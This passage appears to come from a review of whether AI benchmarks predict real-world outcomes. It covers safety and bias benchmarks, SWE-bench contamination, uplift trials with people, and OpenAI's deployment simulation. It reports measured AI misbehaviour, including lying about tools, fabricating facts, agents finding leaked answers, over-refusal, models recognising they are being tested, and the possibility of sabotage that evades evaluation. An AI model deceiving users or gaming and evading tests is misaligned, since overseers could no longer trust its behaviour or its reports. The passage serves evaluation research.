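The safety benchmarks often failed the first check too. Correlations between benchmarks of the same property, whether bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content, were frequently close to zero or negative. A model's good rank on one refusal benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will rank well on another.

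The benchmarks may still be valid, because the groups were broad. A model might refuse to help with weapons but not with fraud, so two benchmarks could each measure a different part of "refusal". Anyone who reads a single score as a measure of safety needs to know which part it covers.

The scoring method also affects the rankings. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, while others ask for free text and have another language model grade it. Using the same format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as measuring the same property. The race and gender versions of one benchmark agreed with each other more than two different benchmarks of gender bias did.

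Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, describe an extreme case in which some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism were almost the worst at completing passages related to the same subject. The passages came from HellaSwag, so the difference may be due to the format, the content or both.

#### A bias test that tracks reasoning

Desai and colleagues examined BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

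Model rankings by accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased. This matters because, as Desai and colleagues note, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

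The method can also confirm that a benchmark fits its label. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, agreed much more with other benchmarks of excessive refusal than with any of the capability groups.

### Trick tests of bias

Many bias benchmarks use artificial sentences designed to provoke a stereotype. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) calls these "trick tests" and compares three of them with more realistic uses. One gives the model a sentence about a physician and a secretary and asks which of them "he" or "she" refers to. Another gives it an occupation followed by "is" and measures whether the next word is more likely to be male or female.

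For the realistic tests, the researchers asked seven models to write bedtime stories about children who grow up to have particular jobs, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. They measured gender bias in the results using the same list of occupations.

The model that looked least biased on a trick test was also the least biased on a realistic test only as often as chance would predict. With seven models, a random choice is right one time in seven, so chance would produce one or two matches across the nine pairings of three trick tests with three realistic ones. Nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and picking the single best model is harder than ranking most of them correctly.

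The realistic tests were also largely uncorrelated with one another, so bias in a model's stories was a poor predictor of bias in its user profiles. Realism therefore did not make a test predictive of bias in general. Lum and colleagues recommend testing bias separately for each use, which fits these results and the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found later. However, nobody measured whether the stories affected what children believed about jobs, so even the realistic tests did not measure harm directly.

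### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

A benchmark can also lose its value if models are trained on its answers or its scoring is wrong. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent changes a project's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 and explained why it stopped using it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

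OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5% required function names that the instructions did not mention, and 18.8% checked for unrelated features.

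The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved all 500 problems correctly might score only about 84%, unless it happened to satisfy the faulty tests. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so models were close to this limit.

The audit covered only problems that models tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this separate weakness from a study that found project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass.

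Answers can leak because the projects and their fixes are public, so they can end up in the text that developers use to train models. Whale Alert reports that models from three companies could reproduce exact fixes. The ranking can change if some models have memorised more answers than others. Suppose model A can solve 60% of new problems and model B can solve 65%. If A has also memorised the answers to a random quarter of the benchmark, it will score 70% and rank above B.

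The two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the function name that a faulty test requires, while a model that solves the problem independently may use a different name and fail.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. The new benchmark draws on more varied code, much of it under restrictive licences that should discourage developers from training on it. Whale Alert reports that models with scores of about 70% on the old benchmark scored about 23% on the public part of the new one. The drop could mean that the new problems are harder, that fewer answers have leaked, or both, but it doesn't show that the new benchmark better predicts real programming work. The research group Epoch AI has also labelled the old benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

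Agents can also find leaked answers during a test. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found solutions to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts or looked up the correct fix in a project's later history. Scoring errors can instead understate an agent's ability. A bug in one benchmark lowered a Claude model's measured performance by 16%, and overly strict marking in another lowered a different Claude model's by 17%. Final scores don't show these problems, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the records of what agents did.

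### Rankings that carried over

Faulty questions do not always change which models score higher. Gevers and Daelemans also tested models on revised versions of the four commonsense benchmarks, in which other researchers had removed or reworded bad questions. On three of the four, the models ranked in much the same order as on the originals. Some of this agreement is automatic, because two of these three contain only questions selected from the originals. But the third had reworded questions, and its ranking was still similar.

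WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, was the exception. It ranked the models differently, and its correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. None of the revised benchmarks reliably predicted the outside tasks better than the originals. Removing errors from a benchmark makes its scores easier to defend, but researchers still have to test whether the scores predict better.

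Public rankings also predicted hidden rankings fairly well on the contest's other track, where teams improved how an agent planned its work. Among 20 teams, public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.87. The average score was 54% on the public test and 43% on the hidden one, so the public scores overestimated performance on new tasks but were still useful for choosing between agents.

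Different agent benchmarks can also agree with each other, though some agree much more closely than others. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.85 would rank most pairs of agents the same way, while two with a correlation of 0.32 would often disagree about which of two agents is better.

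## AI benchmarks checked against trials with people

Benchmarks usually test a model working alone, but people often use AI to help with their own work. Researchers can measure how much AI helps by running a randomised trial, called an *uplift study*, in which some participants can use AI and others cannot. The trial's outcome, such as whether programmers finish sooner, is much closer to the real-world outcome a benchmark is meant to predict than a score on a second benchmark is.

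Most of these trials compare people's results with and without AI, using models from a single period. Each trial therefore gives only one or two results, too few to calculate how well benchmark scores correlate with people's results across models. But a trial can show whether a high benchmark score was a good reason to expect a large benefit.

### Medical advice for the public

*CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

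*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an Oxford-led trial of large language models (LLMs) that randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever source they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, then named conditions that could explain the symptoms and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

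When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. None of the three groups of people using the models named a relevant condition more than 34.5% of the time or chose the right action more than 44.2% of the time.

The control group chose what to do about as well as the people using AI, and was better at naming a condition (47.0%). Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

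In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% of its conversations, partly because users left out important symptoms. The models also tended to suggest several conditions, and users often failed to choose the right ones for their final answer.

#### Exam questions and simulated patients

The team also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results, using questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were nearly always higher than the users' success rates, and users did not necessarily do well on the conditions where the models scored high.

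The team then replaced the human participants with another language model, which played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied less and were only weakly related to people's results on the same problems.

Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a chatbot followed medical flowcharts with 99.10% accuracy across 37,200 simulated cases. A chatbot that asks specific questions may well get more information from real patients than GPT-4o did, but only a trial with people could show this.

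The Oxford trial was itself a constructed test, since the participants were not ill. Real patients can check their own symptoms and answer follow-up questions about them, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The trial is strong evidence that the models' own accuracy poorly predicted users' accuracy, but weaker evidence of how often real patients would make mistakes.

### Experienced programmers

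In early 2025, the best AI models solved 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI later dropped because of faulty tests and leaked answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 developers to test whether such models would also save programmers time. The developers had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years.

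Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked each developer to list real tasks from their own project and estimate how long each would take with and without AI. They then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

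The measure was the percentage change in average completion time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The simple ratio of average times gave a 34% increase, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' own estimates of difficulty.

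The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

#### How a capable model can slow people down

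A model that solves half of all problems can slow an expert down. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes without AI. Asking the model and checking its answer takes 35 minutes, and if the answer is wrong, the developer then has to do the whole task without AI. If the model is right half the time, the average is 65 minutes. If it is right 80% of the time, the average falls to 47 minutes.

| Share of tasks the model gets right | Average time with AI | Change from 60 minutes |
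|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71 minutes | +18% |
| 50% | 65 minutes | +8% |
| 58% | 60 minutes | None |
| 80% | 47 minutes | −22% |

In this example, a model that scores 50% on the benchmark is impressive but doesn't help the developer. A beginner who would need three hours for the same task would save time even with a model that scores 40%.

In their trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They examined 21 possible reasons why AI slowed the developers down and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size, which averaged over a million lines of code. They warn that the result may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

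### Passing the tests and being accepted

SWE-bench Verified grades solutions with automated tests, but in a real project a maintainer also has to accept them. To measure the difference, METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 solutions by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

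The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the solutions than when the automated tests did (95% confidence interval roughly 19 to 30). Without the adjustment, METR's figures imply that maintainers would have accepted about 37% of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some rejected solutions had poor style, and some broke other code or did not fix the problem.

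Models may also rank differently on code quality than on test results. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 problems, about the same as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR found its code quality substantially weaker.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human solutions. The study shows that the benchmark score overstates how much finished work an agent produces in one attempt, which makes the slowdown in the earlier trial a little less surprising.

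### Newer tools and missing tasks

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer AI agents. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

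Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

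This is similar to range restriction, because the tasks on which AI would help most never entered the trial. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work. AI would save 5% of the time on 70 of those hours and 60% on the other 30, or 21.5 hours in total. If the developer keeps the tasks in those 30 hours out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people how much AI helps them, but the answers depend on whether they ask about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median worker said that AI made them three times as fast. The workers gave lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times, for how much more valuable their work had become. These estimates can differ because AI speeds up work that people would otherwise have skipped. A worker might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but without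 AI they wouldn't have bothered to make it.

These estimates may be far too high, since the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), some Anthropic employees estimated in October 2026 that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which was reviewing Anthropic's internal data, considered such answers very weak evidence.

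### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous biological work. Much of the evidence for this came from written tests. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions, while expert virologists correctly answered 22.1% of those in their own specialities.

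*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

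The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the companies' safety filters off. The researchers chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

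Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is reasonable evidence of a small benefit, but the steps are not independent, because someone who gets past an early step has a better chance at the next. The researchers also decided on the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

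AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059).

#### What forecasters expected

Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the trial's core tasks.

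Both figures were much too high, so a large part of the forecasters' error was underestimating how hard the work is for beginners, with or without AI. They also expected AI to multiply the chance of success by about 2.25, which the trial does not rule out because 2.25 is inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

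The trial therefore disproved a forecast that a quarter of beginners would succeed with AI, but it did not disprove a forecast that AI would double a very small chance of success. Forecasts of that second kind may matter more for a safety decision.

### Why people gained less than the scores suggested

Poor communication between people and models best explains the medical results. The same models did well when they received the full descriptions, so they had the necessary knowledge. But users left out symptoms and could not tell good suggestions from bad ones.

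Something similar may have happened in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. But people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone was probably not enough. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

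The benchmark more likely failed to predict the slowdown in software because it leaves out much of a programmer's work, such as reviewing code and meeting a project's standards. Communication is a weaker explanation here, because the developers were experts and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

A Harvard study followed more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After the companies introduced AI agents, their developers wrote 30% more code but did not complete planned tasks and features at a significantly higher rate. The average time to review and accept a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Companies chose when to adopt AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised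 trial, but it suggests that faster coding moved the delay to another stage.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases in which benchmark results and practical usefulness differed. One of their explanations is that benchmarks measure immediate success and miss later effects, as when students finish an exercise with AI but learn less from it. Short trials can miss these effects too. The cases help identify possible causes, but they cannot show how common the problem is, because Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures.

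The biology trial's small sample could explain why it found no clear effect. The medical trial had over a thousand participants, and its control group was significantly better at naming conditions, so a small sample cannot explain that result. In the first software trial, the interval for the effect excluded zero, but 16 developers are too few to represent programmers in general.

### When trials agreed with benchmarks

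Trials have found large benefits from AI when the task resembled a benchmark problem. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. The task was short and self-contained, and automated tests checked the result, so good benchmark scores would have correctly suggested a benefit. Becker and colleagues doubt that the task represents most programming, partly because models have probably seen many similar programs in training.

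A newer trial confirmed the benchmark ranking of two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, which scores higher on benchmarks. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

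This design avoids the problem of missing tasks, because everyone does the same task and nobody has to work without AI. It also compares the models directly, unlike a trial of AI against no AI. But the trial was a pilot with two models from one company, and its task resembles a benchmark because a computer can measure the result. It shows that the model that does better on benchmarks can also be the one that helps people more. Predicting which model helps more is easier than predicting how much either would help compared with no AI.

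### Ranking the evidence

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological threats, proposes an order for the different kinds of evidence about AI and biological risk. From weakest to strongest, SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* lists:

1. Theoretical arguments.
2. Evaluations of models, including benchmarks.
3. Trials that measure whether AI helps people in a real laboratory.
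4. Actual incidents and near-misses.

SecureBio compares evaluations to laboratory tests of drugs, and trials with people to clinical trials. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while a large enough trial costs millions. SecureBio therefore argues that it would be a mistake to ignore evaluations and wait for trials.

The order is sensible for studies of similar quality, but a laboratory trial can still be weak evidence. SecureBio itself warns that people may read a trial as showing "no risk" when its design could not have detected any. The biology trial could easily be misread this way because so few people in either group finished.

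#### Results that arrive after the models have changed

Trials take so long that newer models are often available before the results. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the Oxford team first published its results in April 2025, and the journal version appeared in February 2026. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months later. They caution against using the trial to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

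The delay is more likely to make a negative result out of date than a positive one. A reader of SecureBio's article pointed out that if one model helps people do something dangerous, a more capable successor presumably will too, unless its safeguards prevent it, whereas a model that fails to help may be followed by one that succeeds. In the programming example, raising the model's success rate from 50% to 80% turned a small loss of time into a large saving, so even a careful trial of the older model would soon have been misleading.

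SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", which are benchmarks that predict the results of trials. Researchers would examine where a model failed to help participants and check whether a benchmark detects the same weakness. They could then use the benchmark to estimate how much each new model would help people, without repeating the trial.

Such a benchmark would be a surrogate endpoint, and it would be just as hard to validate as one for cancer drugs. Researchers could use records of participants' conversations to learn why a model failed to help, but not to establish that a rise in the benchmark score leads to a similar rise in people's success. To establish that, they need trials of several models with different scores. The biology trial provides only one comparison, between a group of models and no AI.

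## Safety evaluations checked against deployed AI systems

A trial with people can show whether AI helps them, but it is a poor way to measure how often a model lies to its users or gives them dangerous advice. AI companies can measure this more directly from their records of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) used OpenAI's records to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

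### Replaying real conversations

Their method, *deployment simulation*, starts with a random sample of recent conversations between users and an older model. For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 for train times and then complained that the answer was out of date. The researchers delete everything after the complaint and have the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply. Another model labels any misbehaviour in the reply, such as inventing a web search result. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast. After release, the same grading model labels GPT-5.4's replies to real users, which gives the criterion.

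Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the other nine concern honesty. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results. For the earlier models they reconstructed what the method would have forecast.

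The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results apply only to ordinary chats.

They compared the method with two simpler forecasts. One reused each rate from the previous model. The other used OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the 20 categories.

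### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

Across three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods could forecast changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the hard prompts predicted seven. Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of all four, and the hard prompts predicted two.

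Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so the test showed no change, while the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. In all five cases where only one of the two methods was right, it was the simulation. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would be right in all five about 6% of the time, so the evidence for the simulation is encouraging but not conclusive.

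Another problem is that the researchers picked the 13 changes because the rates had changed a lot, which nobody knows before release. On the other 14 changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts were right nine times.

A developer needs to know how often a forecast of a large change is correct. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. This test is stricter than the one used by Williams and colleagues, who compared simulated rates for the new and old models so that errors common to both simulations would cancel out.

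### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared 60 forecast rates for three models with the real rates. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as one from 100 to 200. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

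| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it showed signs of thinking it was in a test, the rarest category. A forecast that only roughly separates common categories from rare ones will have a high correlation.

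Across the 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 correlate 0.88 with its published real rates on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.2's rates, used as the forecast without any simulation, correlate 0.87.

Comparing the forecast *change* in each category with the actual change removes most of this effect. The correlation is then only 0.39 (95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 0.7). Leaving out calculator hacking, the worst forecast, raises it to 0.73. The simulation seems to predict some of the change, but one large error can hide this. Both correlations may be slightly too high, because the forecast and actual changes start from the same measurement of GPT-5.2 and share any error in it.

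#### Whether it beat assuming no change

Before the release, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real number of cases would be if the forecast were right. The simulation's forecasts scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better (P = 0.66).

The simulation could still be useful despite this result, because the scoring method gives most weight to common misbehaviour and the result depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation did far worse than the method it was compared with on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but far better on lying about tools.

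Williams and colleagues also point out that the simulation's forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Assuming no change is bound to do badly in these categories, because they were chosen for having changed. The simulation was closer in only three of the nine more stable categories. A developer that relied on it would have had better warning of some large changes, but also some false alarms.

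### The 21-fold error

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later applied their method to that release, an automated search of the simulated replies found the behaviour, so the method could have revealed a new problem in advance. The researchers knew of no other new kind of misalignment in these releases, so they could test this on only one case.

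For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The rate was forecast to fall far below GPT-5.2's, but it tripled.

An error like this could arise because users had started asking for different things, or because the simulated replies differed from what the model would really produce. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the users' messages came from those same conversations, any remaining error came from the simulation. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

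The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed the mismatch. Their explanation is plausible because the behaviour involves a browser tool, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

#### Simulating an agent's tools

Tools are a bigger problem for coding agents, which may use them hundreds of times in one task. An unreleased model cannot safely work on live systems, since it might cause the harm researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

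A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and judged which was real. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

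That shows the imitation was realistic, but not that it can forecast a new model's behaviour. A new model may take a different path from the old one, which makes the record of the original session less helpful. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section of forecasts based on internal coding sessions.

### How independent the test was

OpenAI employees ran the study, using OpenAI's models, conversations and graders. Their precautions included registering their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance. But they improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main results therefore come from forecasts completed after the release, though before the researchers had seen the outcomes.

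The revised forecasts significantly beat the hard prompts (P = 0.006), whereas the original ones did not (P = 0.13). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their figures for the simpler forecasts. Correcting these weakened the result to P = 0.047, and the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation. Neither the original nor the revised forecasts significantly beat the previous model's rates. The researchers published both corrections even though these made their own method look worse, which is a reason to trust the rest of the report.

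The criterion is itself imperfect because the same grading model labels the simulated and the real replies, and it may make the same mistakes in both. If it misses half of all lies, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though the true rate is twice as high. The grader also judges one reply at a time and does not measure whether anyone came to harm. For some categories it relies on the tested model's written reasoning, which may stop being reliable if future models learn to leave out their real reasons.

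Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

#### Using public conversations

Researchers without access to private records can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models respond to 100,000 of these conversations.

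The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, slightly better than chance. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though not statistically significantly.

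An outside group could use WildChat to compare models from several companies on the same conversations. WildChat may work less well for models from developers other than OpenAI, since its chats came from users of OpenAI's models. Checking the forecasts would require the real rates, which only the developers have.

### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

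Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the uneven sample. If a failure happens only when users ask about laboratory equipment, and one conversation in 1,000 is about this, a million replays of such conversations would provide as much information about the failure as a billion ordinary ones. But researchers would need to know which conversations the failure occurs in, and for a new kind of failure they usually don't.

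Old conversations also cannot show how people will use new abilities. If a new model can control a user's computer but the old one could not, nobody will have asked the old one to do it. Replaying a single reply misses problems that develop over a long exchange, although the researchers' early attempts to simulate several turns did not improve the forecasts. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

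### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

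GPT-5.2 seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests did resemble tests, because they involved school assignments or users trying out the model.

Without being asked about testing, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming. It never did so in runs on ordinary programming and mathematics tests, although it could identify nearly all of those as tests when asked. The rate was 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones.

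#### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They tried to make this more dangerous situation look real by copying the tools and instructions of Claude Code, an existing coding assistant, and having a model play the user and imitate the tools.

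They first checked how realistic this set-up was for ordinary work. They collected records of their own institute's use of Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them in the simulation. When shown one real and one simulated record, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time.

However, when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could usually tell the evaluation from real use. Their reasoning often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by an unrealistic *environment*, such as an obviously fake tool, from awareness caused by the *task*. Better simulation can fix an unrealistic environment, but awareness caused by the task is harder to avoid. Developers don't yet give models many such tasks, so for a model with this information,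 the task itself is good evidence of a test.

Deployment simulation largely avoids this problem because it uses tasks people already gave to models. But few of those tasks offer a chance to do something catastrophic, so these tests, though the most realistic, are the least likely to show what a model would do if it had one.

The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged them all to be false alarms. A model that sabotages research only when it is sure it won't be caught could still have passed.

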